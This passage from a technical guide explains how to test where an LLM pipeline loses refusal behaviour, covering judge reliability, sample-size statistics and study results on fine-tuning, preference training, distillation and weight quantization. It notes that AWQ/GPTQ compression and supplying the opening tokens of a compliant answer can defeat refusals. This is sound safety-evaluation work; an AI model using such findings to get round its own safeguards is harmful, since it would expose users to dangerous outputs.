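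The choice of judge can change the verdict. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* gave the same responses from three versions of OLMo 3 to three judges, and each judge rated a different version least safe. Claude Haiku picked the version trained by reinforcement learning on general tasks (67% unsafe), a GPT model picked the one trained on mathematics (41%), and Claude Opus picked the base model (28%). Haiku was the strictest overall and was often the only one to object to borderline explanations. But when Kadadekar had a second judge relabel 11,470 responses, none of the ten quantized models with large losses of refusal changed category. A change of judge will usually not overturn a large fall in refusals, though it may overturn a difference of a few points.

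Judges are also less reliable on some topics. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes declined to score answers about chemical and biological weapons, and the researchers left those answers out. Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* tested three equivalent versions on one model and found an average κ of 0.75 between them. MLCommons, which relies on automatic judges for its draft jailbreak benchmark, warned that their error rates in version 0.5 were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

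For most searches, a trained classifier or a strong model is the better judge. Its version and instructions should stay the same throughout, and people should check a sample of its labels. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, two people each labelled 200 responses without knowing which model or compression setting had produced them. Recalculating the results from their labels changed the main rates by at most two points.

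### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a version refuses 360 of 400 prompts, or 90%. Another 400 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different rate. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) = 0.029

or about 3 points either way. Close to 100% the simple formula works less well, and the Wilson interval, which allows for the ceiling, is better. For the invented company's starting model, with 384 refusals out of 400, it runs from 93.6% to 97.5%.

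Comparing two versions takes more prompts, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the true rates are 95% and 90%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each version answers its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per version is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number.

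The comparison usually needs fewer prompts if both versions get the same ones. Some prompts are hard for every version, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty by counting only the prompts whose labels changed. If 6% of prompts go from refusal to compliance and 1% go the other way, about 220 prompts are enough for the same statistical power. Pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed if the two versions' answers to a prompt were unrelated.

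The standard paired test is McNemar's. In the invented pipeline, the starting model refuses 384 prompts and the student saved after distillation refuses 372. The paired counts might be:

| | Student refuses | Student does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model refuses** | 368 | 16 |
| **Starting model does not refuse** | 4 | 12 |

Twenty prompts changed, 16 of them for the worse. If the two versions were equally likely to refuse, each change would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 in either direction is

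2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.012

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four heads in 20 tosses. An unpaired comparison of 384 with 372 gives a probability of about 0.06, so it would miss a fall that the paired test detects. Whether a real fall of 3 points should count as a failure is a separate question that depends on the threshold.

### False alarms

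A version can appear to have lost refusals when only a measurement setting, such as sampling temperature, has changed. One OLMo 3 version in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* gave unsafe answers to between 3.0% and 4.1% of SORRY-Bench prompts at temperatures up to 1.0, and to 8.3% at 1.3. The length limit also matters, because an answer cut off after 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) may end before the harmful part begins. A deliberate change to either setting counts as a separate serving stage.

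Turning sampling off does not remove all the variation. The researchers ran that OLMo 3 version twice, with the model always picking the most likely next word, and got unsafe rates of 3.9% and 3.0%. Only 63% of the SORRY-Bench responses were identical. In another pair of runs, a retrained model looked 3.0 points less safe than the original in one and 5.5 points safer in the other. The researchers suspected that rounding differed as batches changed. The judge was not the main cause, since all five gradings of the same saved answer agreed 98.7% of the time.

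They responded by drawing eight responses to each prompt. If *p* is the chance that a version refuses a given prompt and *K* is the number of responses, the variance of a prompt's average score is

variance of *p* across prompts + (1/*K*) × average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Drawing more responses to each prompt reduces only the error from random variation among those responses. A team needs more prompts to reduce the effect of an unlucky choice of prompts, so eight responses to each of 50 prompts give a less precise estimate than one response to each of 400. The comparison must also group responses by prompt instead of treating all eight as if they came from separate prompts.

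A mismatched chat template can look like damage from training. In the study, the OLMo 3 base model received prompts in a plain layout, while later versions received them in a chat template, so the measured change from base to SFT includes the effects of both training and layout. In a company's pipeline, a more likely mistake is a script that gives a distilled student its teacher's template. Printing the exact text each version receives and comparing it with that version's training format will catch this.

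The judge may also react to style. Suppose every version truly refuses 95% of harmful prompts, and the judge recognises 98% of refusals and mistakes 2% of compliant answers for refusals. The measured rate is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%

If a stage makes refusals longer and less formulaic, and the judge recognises only 88% of them, the measured rate drops to 83.7% although the model refuses as often as before. Such changes in style appear in Kadadekar's data, where the compressed models that lost the most refusals also tended to lose their stock opening phrases and write longer refusal-like text. The human check should therefore sample every version separately, because a judge that is accurate on average may be less accurate on one of them.

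Running the starting model through the whole procedure twice, with different batches and seeds, can reveal several of these problems with little effort. If the two runs differ by more than the expected margin, the test needs to be fixed before the search begins.

### The threshold and the undecided band

The threshold should mark the smallest drop in refusals that would change what the team does. Kadadekar counted a drop of 10 percentage points as serious, and the invented company could adopt the same rule. Its starting model has a refusal rate of 96%, so the threshold would be 86%.

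A version close to 86% could fall on either side by luck, so the test needs a band in which it returns "undecided". With 400 prompts, the Wilson interval clears the threshold when the measured rate is more than

1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 400) = 0.034

above or below it. A version therefore passes with 358 or more refusals, fails with 330 or fewer, and is undecided in between. The version after pruning, with 360 refusals, narrowly passes, and the version after weight quantization, with 280, clearly fails.

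This rule requires positive evidence for a pass. If a version passed whenever it was not significantly worse than the starting model, smaller tests would be easier to pass. With only 40 prompts, a fall from 38 refusals to 34 would not be statistically significant, so the version would pass with little evidence that it was sound.

If the result is undecided, the team can add prompts. AILuminate's demonstration set and SORRY-Bench together have 1,640, and using 1,600 of them would halve the band to 1.7 points on each side of the threshold. The team should plan this extension in advance, because adding a few prompts at a time and stopping as soon as the result leaves the band makes a chance verdict more likely. To avoid this, the team can plan to check the result exactly twice and allot half of the 5% error rate to each check. A version whose true rate is almost exactly 86% may still be undecided,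 and Bayesian updating lets the team continue the search without forcing a verdict.

The team has to settle all of this before the search because the threshold partly determines which stage fails first. By the raw rates in the invented pipeline, the first failing stage is preference training at a threshold of 94.5%, task fine-tuning at 92%, and weight quantization at 86%. Someone who had seen the rates and already suspected the fine-tuning data could unintentionally choose the threshold that confirmed the suspicion.

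Choosing prompts based on how the deployed model answered them is just as risky. Suppose every version refuses a certain kind of prompt nine times out of ten, so no stage is at fault. If the team keeps only the prompts that the deployed model happened to answer, the deployed model scores 0% on them, while every earlier version scores about 90% on a fresh run. The search will then return the last stage. Prompts from the failure report can suggest what kinds of request to include, but the team should write or draw new prompts of those kinds and run every version on them, including the deployed one. It should also keep some prompts out of the search so that it can later use them to check the suspected stage.

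## What training stages do to refusal

A team with a working refusal test can start by checking the stages that most often weaken refusals. Researchers have studied fine-tuning far more than distillation or preference training, and reinforcement learning least of all.

Most of these studies report the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers, so a higher number means weaker refusals. The prompts and judges differ between studies, so the rates can't be compared directly.

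### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when nothing in the training data is harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on newer models. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five ordinary datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general instructions with answers, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

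Most runs used LoRA, a common way to train an adapter, and each of these runs used only 1,600 examples. For two of the models, Cao and colleagues also trained all the weights on the general instructions. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which produced 138 fine-tuned models, and gave each model 288 harmful requests. They counted refusal as weakened if the model's compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points.

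That happened in 81 of the 90 runs on general instructions and in 3 of the 48 runs on mathematics or medicine. For example, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. It began to explain after fine-tuning on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused when it was fine-tuned on 1,600 mathematics problems instead. The table gives the share of harmful requests that four of the models answered.

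| Model and method | Before | After general instructions | After mathematics or medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B, LoRA | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, all weights | 3.1% | 40.6–70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen3 32B, LoRA | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Ministral 8B, LoRA | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |

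How much refusal weakened depended on the data, the model and the training method. In the LoRA runs, Alpaca and Dolly each raised compliance by a median of 22 points, and Code-Alpaca raised it by a median of 15. Training all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did. Only three runs on mathematics data weakened refusal. All three were on OLMo 2 13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points, so a dataset that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

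The random seed mattered too. Runs that differed only in their seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. A single rebuild is therefore weak evidence in an omission test that involves retraining, and a team with the resources should use two or three seeds before blaming the omitted stage.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a narrow task, caused "substantial safety degradation" in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, although the same Llama model kept refusing in Cao and colleagues' runs. Differences in the training settings or test prompts probably explain the disagreement. Either way, narrow training data is not enough reason to rule out a stage.

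Individual examples within a dataset also differ in how much harm they do. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), training on a filtered version of an instruction dataset made four models with up to 8 billion parameters harder to attack while keeping their abilities similar.

### What the fine-tuned models still represent

One explanation Qi and colleagues suggested is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. The model might, for instance, lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) as input. They trained the probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

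At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests just as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the separation had typically shrunk to 38% of its original size in the models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the other models. The information that a request is harmful is therefore still in the model, but the activations just before the answer reflect it less. Cao and colleagues do not claim that this change causes the loss of refusals.

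The probe is a quick way to compare versions because it needs only one pass through the model per request, with no generated answer and no judge. Among fine-tuned versions of the same model, those with a smaller separation before the answer showed more harmful compliance, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.93.

The probe can't replace the refusal test, because the same loss of separation doesn't correspond to the same loss of refusal in every model. Five versions of Gemma 3 12B kept only 42–50% of the separation, though their compliance rose by at most 8 points. Versions of Qwen3 32B that lost 11 to 20 points of refusal kept 57–76%. Cao and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether the probe would detect damage from preference training.

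### Preference and reinforcement training in OLMo 3

The twelve 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* are the best public record of the later training stages. Ai2 started from one base model and trained an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning first. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Five more versions, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL.

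Each version answered each of 436 SORRY-Bench prompts and 1,200 AILuminate prompts once. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the final answers as safe or unsafe, and SORRY-Bench's judge scored how often the model fulfilled the requests.

| Version | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, fulfilled (own judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
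| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
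| RL-Zero, mix | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |

The Instruct branch was safest right after SFT. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches on both prompt sets. The rise from 3.0% to 5.3% on SORRY-Bench amounts to about ten prompts and could be chance. The rise from 4.8% to 8.9% on AILuminate is much less likely to be chance, since two runs of the same SFT version differed by only 0.6 points on that benchmark.

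Whether DPO would count as the faulty stage depends on the judge. If a team took the SFT version of either branch as its starting model and failed any version more than 10 points worse, DPO would pass under Haiku's labels. It would fail in both branches under the raw scores from SORRY-Bench's own judge, which show rises of 10.7 and 11.4 points.

Reinforcement learning restored some of the lost refusals, mainly in the Think branch, where the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 12.2% to 7.6%. In the Instruct branch, the number of unsafe answers fell by only about six on SORRY-Bench, and the unsafe rate rose slightly on AILuminate. The RL-Zero versions suggest that the effect depends heavily on what the training rewards. The version trained to follow instructions gave far fewer unsafe answers than the base model, while the one trained on general tasks gave more.

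The researchers warn that the released versions differ in their training data and objectives as well as in method. The final Think model was less safe than the final Instruct model by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate, but because of these differences, the gap doesn't show that training a model to reason made it less safe. This matters less when searching the Olmo 3 pipeline, because a stage includes its data and the search only has to find where safety fell. But the DPO result may not apply to another company's pipeline, where the preference pairs will be different. Some of Olmo 3's pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and DPO might not reduce safety when the pairs don't do that.

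### Other evidence on preference training

Lu and colleagues also saw refusals weaken from one DPO checkpoint to the next in small models they had built to study the last part of pretraining. But preference training can strengthen refusals when the data favor refusing.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, once with SFT and once with ORPO, a form of preference training that does not need a separate SFT stage. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, some of them disguised with jailbreak techniques, and how often the models refused harmless prompts from XSTest.

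| Model | Unsafe answers: base | SFT | ORPO | Over-refusal: SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 34.3% | 1.2% | 59.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3% | 7.4% | 3.8% | 62.4% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave fewer unsafe answers and less over-refusal on every model. The training data was only loosely matched, though Nguyen and colleagues describe it as matched. The SFT data combined 4,000 safety prompts with 16,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, while the ORPO data was 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. Alpaca weakened refusals in every run where Cao and colleagues used it, so some of ORPO's advantage may come from leaving it out.

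Preference training can also leave refusals unchanged. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 harmful prompts it had not seen in training. A team can't tell from the training log whether a preference stage weakened refusals, so it has to test the model's answers.

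### Turning on reasoning without retraining

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* also tested four sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning off and on, using the same weights and the same 1,636 prompts. Unlike the comparison of OLMo 3 branches, this test holds the training fixed.

| Size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on | Rise when unsafe reasoning also counts |
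|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | 10.0 points |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | 13.4 points |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | 6.5 points |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | 5.2 points |

Unsafe answers became more common at every size, most clearly in the three smaller models. The increases were larger under SORRY-Bench's own judge, from 37.1% to 58.6% for the largest model. Prefix tests should therefore hold the reasoning mode constant, along with the other serving settings.

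### When refusal appears in OLMo 2

Researchers can also examine the activations of the released versions to see when refusal develops. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. If a model stops refusing when researchers remove this direction from its activations, its refusals depended on it.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared five released versions of OLMo 2 1B in this way, using 60 harmful prompts from AdvBench. The base model rarely refused, and removing the refusal direction made almost no difference to how often it did. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and removing the direction reduced its refusals. The reduction was much larger after DPO and reinforcement learning, although the direction barely changed after SFT.

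In this model, the internal pattern behind refusal was in place by the end of SFT, and the later versions kept it. Labunets cautions that the versions differ in data and training history, so the comparison can't show what any single stage caused. It also can't explain the DPO result in OLMo 3, which is a different model. All the versions from SFT onward refused nearly every prompt, so the comparison would have missed a moderate weakening of refusals on harder prompts.

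### Distillation

Distillation can make a model less safe even when the teacher refuses well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this when they tried to use distillation to make models safer, in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*.

Researchers collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three chat models on them with LoRA. They then tested the models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts. All three chat models gave unsafe answers more often after the training than before.

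A model judge labelled 57.2% of the teacher's responses as simple refusals and 33.1% as what Zhang and colleagues called "boundary" responses, which went beyond a plain refusal. Some of these carefully discussed a controversial piece of history or steered a dangerous role-play towards something harmless. The researchers then repeated the training with only the simple refusals.

| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
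|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Removing the boundary responses from the distillation data left Llama and Qwen safer than they had been before distillation. Gemma still became less safe, but by less than half as much as it did without the filtering. Some of the improvement may come from less training, since the filtered dataset was smaller. Training on all the responses lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 5 to 8 points. Accuracy was still well below its starting level with the filtered data, so the filtering did not prevent the broader damage.

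The increases for Gemma and Qwen were consistent across several random seeds. Llama's was not, although Llama gave fewer safe answers and more irrelevant or garbled ones. Unsafe answers also rose in larger students, by 8.4 points in Llama 2 13B, 6.8 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 in Qwen3 14B. Training all of Gemma 2 2B's weights instead of an adapter gave almost the same result, 19.8%.

Distillation on harmless data can do more damage still. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three chat models from larger models of the same families, using the harmless instructions in Dolly and the teacher's probabilities for each word. They did this once with each model's usual chat template and once in plain text. They also fine-tuned the students on the same data without a teacher, which makes it possible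 to see what the teacher added. These are the results on the benchmark where each student lost the most:

| Student and benchmark | Before | Fine-tuned, chat template | Distilled, chat template | Distilled, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

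Fine-tuning without a teacher weakened refusals in Gemma and Qwen as much as distillation did, so the teacher was probably not the cause in those models. Only Llama's refusals weakened much more with a teacher. A team whose search ends at distillation should therefore examine the training text and its format before the teacher.

The training format made a large difference, although all the models were tested with the chat template. Gemma answered 16.9% of the SORRY-Bench requests when only the teacher's input had the chat template during training, 18.3% when only the student's did, and 51.4% when both did. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals mainly to the student's template, but their figures suggest that the combination mattered more.

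### Students that never learned to refuse

All the students in these two distillation experiments were chat models that already refused harmful requests, so distillation can be said to have weakened their refusals. In many pipelines, the student starts as a base model. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that base models refuse very little, so in those pipelines distillation has little refusal to weaken.

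A prefix test does not distinguish between the two cases. Suppose that in the invented pipeline the large model refuses 94% of harmful prompts before distillation and the student refuses only 40% afterward. If the student was a chat model that had refused 95% before training, distillation removed more than half of its refusals. If it was a base model that had refused 5%, distillation raised its refusal rate. The test measures the same fall from 94% to 40% in both cases because it compares the student with the large model, which is a different model.

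To find out whether the student lost its refusals or never had them, the team should run the refusal test on the student as it was before distillation, using a plain-text layout if it has no chat format. A student that lost its refusals may need different data or gentler training. One that never learned them needs examples of refusal, which a dataset of only helpful answers to harmless questions doesn't contain. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found that a student trained only on harmless answers picked up its teacher's medical skill without its safety. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest adding short, simple refusals first and checking their effect, because more elaborate ones may backfire.

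### Which training stage to suspect first

If a team knows nothing about its pipeline except the kind of each stage, this is a reasonable order of suspicion:

1. Fine-tuning on general instructions that include few or no refusals, especially if it trained all the weights.
2. Distillation, which moves to the top if the student did not refuse before it or if the data contained no refusals.
3. Preference training on pairs chosen mainly for helpfulness or style.
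4. Fine-tuning on a narrow task.
5. Reinforcement learning.

Only the top place in the ranking is well supported. It rests on 90 runs across eight open models, and refusals weakened in nine out of ten runs. The evidence on distillation comes from smaller models, with losses that ranged from almost nothing to 35 points. Preference training is third because it weakened refusals in several OLMo models but strengthened them in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. Reinforcement learning is last mostly because there is little evidence that it weakens refusals, but the RL-Zero model trained on general tasks is a reason not to rule it out.

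No study has tested all five with the same prompts and judge, and the contents of the training data often mattered more than the method. A team that knows what its data contain should therefore adjust the order. For example, if the preference pairs reward compliance with harmful requests, the team should check preference training first.

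## What compression and serving changes do to refusal

Developers usually compress a model after training and expect its behaviour to stay the same. Studies disagree about whether it does, sometimes even for the same model. Storing the weights of Llama 3.2 1B in 4 bits lowered its refusal rate by more than 60 percentage points in one study and by less than half a point in another.

### How weight quantization works

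Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantization software divides the weights into small groups and picks a step size for each group. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.14 and 0.04, and the step is 0.10. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.10 turns them into 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.

A layer of the model multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the results. If the inputs are 1, 2, 5 and 1, the original weights give

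0.70 × 1 − 0.33 × 2 + 0.14 × 5 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.78

and the rounded weights give

0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 + 0.10 × 5 + 0 × 1 = 0.60

One large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the first weight were 2.10, the step would be about 0.30, and both 0.14 and 0.04 would become 0. Smaller groups limit this damage, but the file must then store more step sizes. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) used a 4-bit format that takes 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5 bits with groups of 32.

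AWQ and GPTQ run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to help choose the rounded values. Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that multiply large inputs. In the example, the third weight multiplies an input of 5. Doubling the weight to 0.28 makes it round to 0.30, and halving that afterward gives 0.15, so the output is 0.85. GPTQ rounds the weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error so far. After the first three weights, the output is 0.14 too low, so GPTQ raises the last weight from 0.04 to 0.18. That rounds to 0.20, and the output is 0.80.

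GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers with the program llama.cpp. Its k-quant methods also compress the step sizes and use more bits for some parts of the model. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits and the M stands for a medium mix of precisions. NF4, another 4-bit format, uses 16 unevenly spaced values that are closer together near zero, where most weights are. K-quants and NF4 don't need calibration data.

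All these methods leave errors, but in different places. AWQ and GPTQ keep errors small on text like the calibration data. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, notes that developers choose this data to preserve a model's capabilities. If the calibration data contains no harmful requests, nothing in the procedure protects weights that matter mainly for refusing them.

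### Large losses with AWQ and GPTQ

Kadadekar reports the largest losses in refusal, from tests of 51 versions of six models. The models came from four families, and none had more than about 7 billion parameters. Six versions were baselines, 34 were GGUF versions at 2 to 8 bits, five used AWQ and six used GPTQ. Quality tests included BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer.

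Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition, including seven of the eleven made with AWQ or GPTQ. Mistral 7B at 2 bits narrowly missed it because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
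|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

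The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

GGUF changed refusal rates much less than AWQ or GPTQ did. By a model judge's labels, the rate changed by at most 2.7 points in GGUF versions with 4 or more bits, 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 at 2 bits. The largest changes were 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. One of the six 4-bit GGUF versions still failed Kadadekar's full set of safety checks, so Kadadekar treats 5 bits as the cautious minimum.

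The judge's figures cast doubt on the table's 13.6-point loss for Llama 3.2 1B. If no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points, the judge cannot have measured a loss that large. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses exceed 50 points by either count. The second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also found these losses, and it was stricter than the first about harmful answers that came with disclaimers.

The 8-point quality gains are odd because rounding a model's weights rarely improves it. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in other software, so a difference in serving, such as in the prompt format, may have contributed to both the gains and the lost refusals.

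Kadadekar also checked 17 of the versions for internal warning signs, but none of the four measurements separated the dangerous versions from the others. The refusal direction, for example, hardly changed, and its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every quantized version (1 would mean no change). Neurons that react differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true in both safe and dangerous versions.

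A screen based on the wording of refusals worked better. It combines changes in how often the most common opening phrase appears, how many different openings the model uses, how evenly it uses them and how long its refusals are. The screen flagged all ten dangerous versions and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low-risk. However, Kadadekar set its weights and cutoffs on those same 45 versions, so another team would have to recalibrate it. The screen also needs responses to harmful prompts, and a team that has those can have a judge model label them instead. Kadadekar paid about $25 to have Claude Sonnet 4 label 11,470 responses.

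### Studies in which refusals held or rose

Other studies have mostly found smaller changes. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 harmful prompts before and after converting them to NF4. Refusals rose slightly in all four ordinary chat models, for example from 75.4% to 78.9% in Qwen3 8B and from 95.8% to 96.2% in Gemma 2 9B. The paper also examined the models' activations just before each answer. In the three Qwen3 models, signs of willingness to comply shifted towards the harmful prompts, although the models did not give more harmful answers.

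Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on AdvBench. They corrected the automatic counts using a sample of responses that two people had labelled. The average refusal rate was 63.6% at 16 bits, 64.8% at 8 bits and 60.0% with NF4.

Models varied widely around the average. By a keyword count, NF4 lowered refusal by 18.5 points in SmolLM2 1.7B but by only 0.4 in Llama 3.2 1B. Over-refusal rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Abbas and colleagues also cite *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), which found that 4-bit quantization made little difference to safety in most models and that sampling temperature mattered more.

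Kaya found that refusal changed in opposite directions in models of similar size. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts in its original form and 34.8% after simple rounding to 4 bits. The rounded model also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

Qwen2.5 3B did not change significantly on the same jailbreak prompts. Kaya then gave it a different set of harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. The 4-bit version continued with harmful content for 24.2% of the requests, up from 18.0%. A refusal test that didn't supply the start of an answer would have missed this weakness.

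English results may not carry over to other languages. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), a model quantized with GPTQ answered 87.0% of English prompts safely, almost the same share as before. That share fell by 6.8 percentage points in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic.

Bias can also change while refusals hold. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark, that give too little information to answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". They asked three models each question five times, then looked at the questions where the uncompressed model never chose the stereotype. After compression to 4 bits, the models chose it at least once on 2.2–5.6% of these questions, and at 3 bits on 6.0–21.1%. Random sampling would produce some of these changes, but probably few, since the figure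 at 8 bits was under 1%.

Ferrara reports that quantized models still refused harmful requests and chose unbiased answers to multiple-choice questions, but put stereotypes into about one in four open-ended answers. Whether stereotypes became more common with heavier compression depended on which judge scored the answers. *QuantiBias* (2026), the benchmark behind Ferrara's article, used only 150 items for each refusal check, so it could have missed a drop of a few percentage points in the refusal rate.

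### Why the results disagree

Model size explains at most some of the disagreement. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often compression changed a model's response to 100 harmful prompts from refusal to compliance or the reverse. NF4 changed 21 responses in Llama 3.2 1B and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but 18 in Mistral 7B. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, the largest of three SmolLM2 models lost the most refusals.

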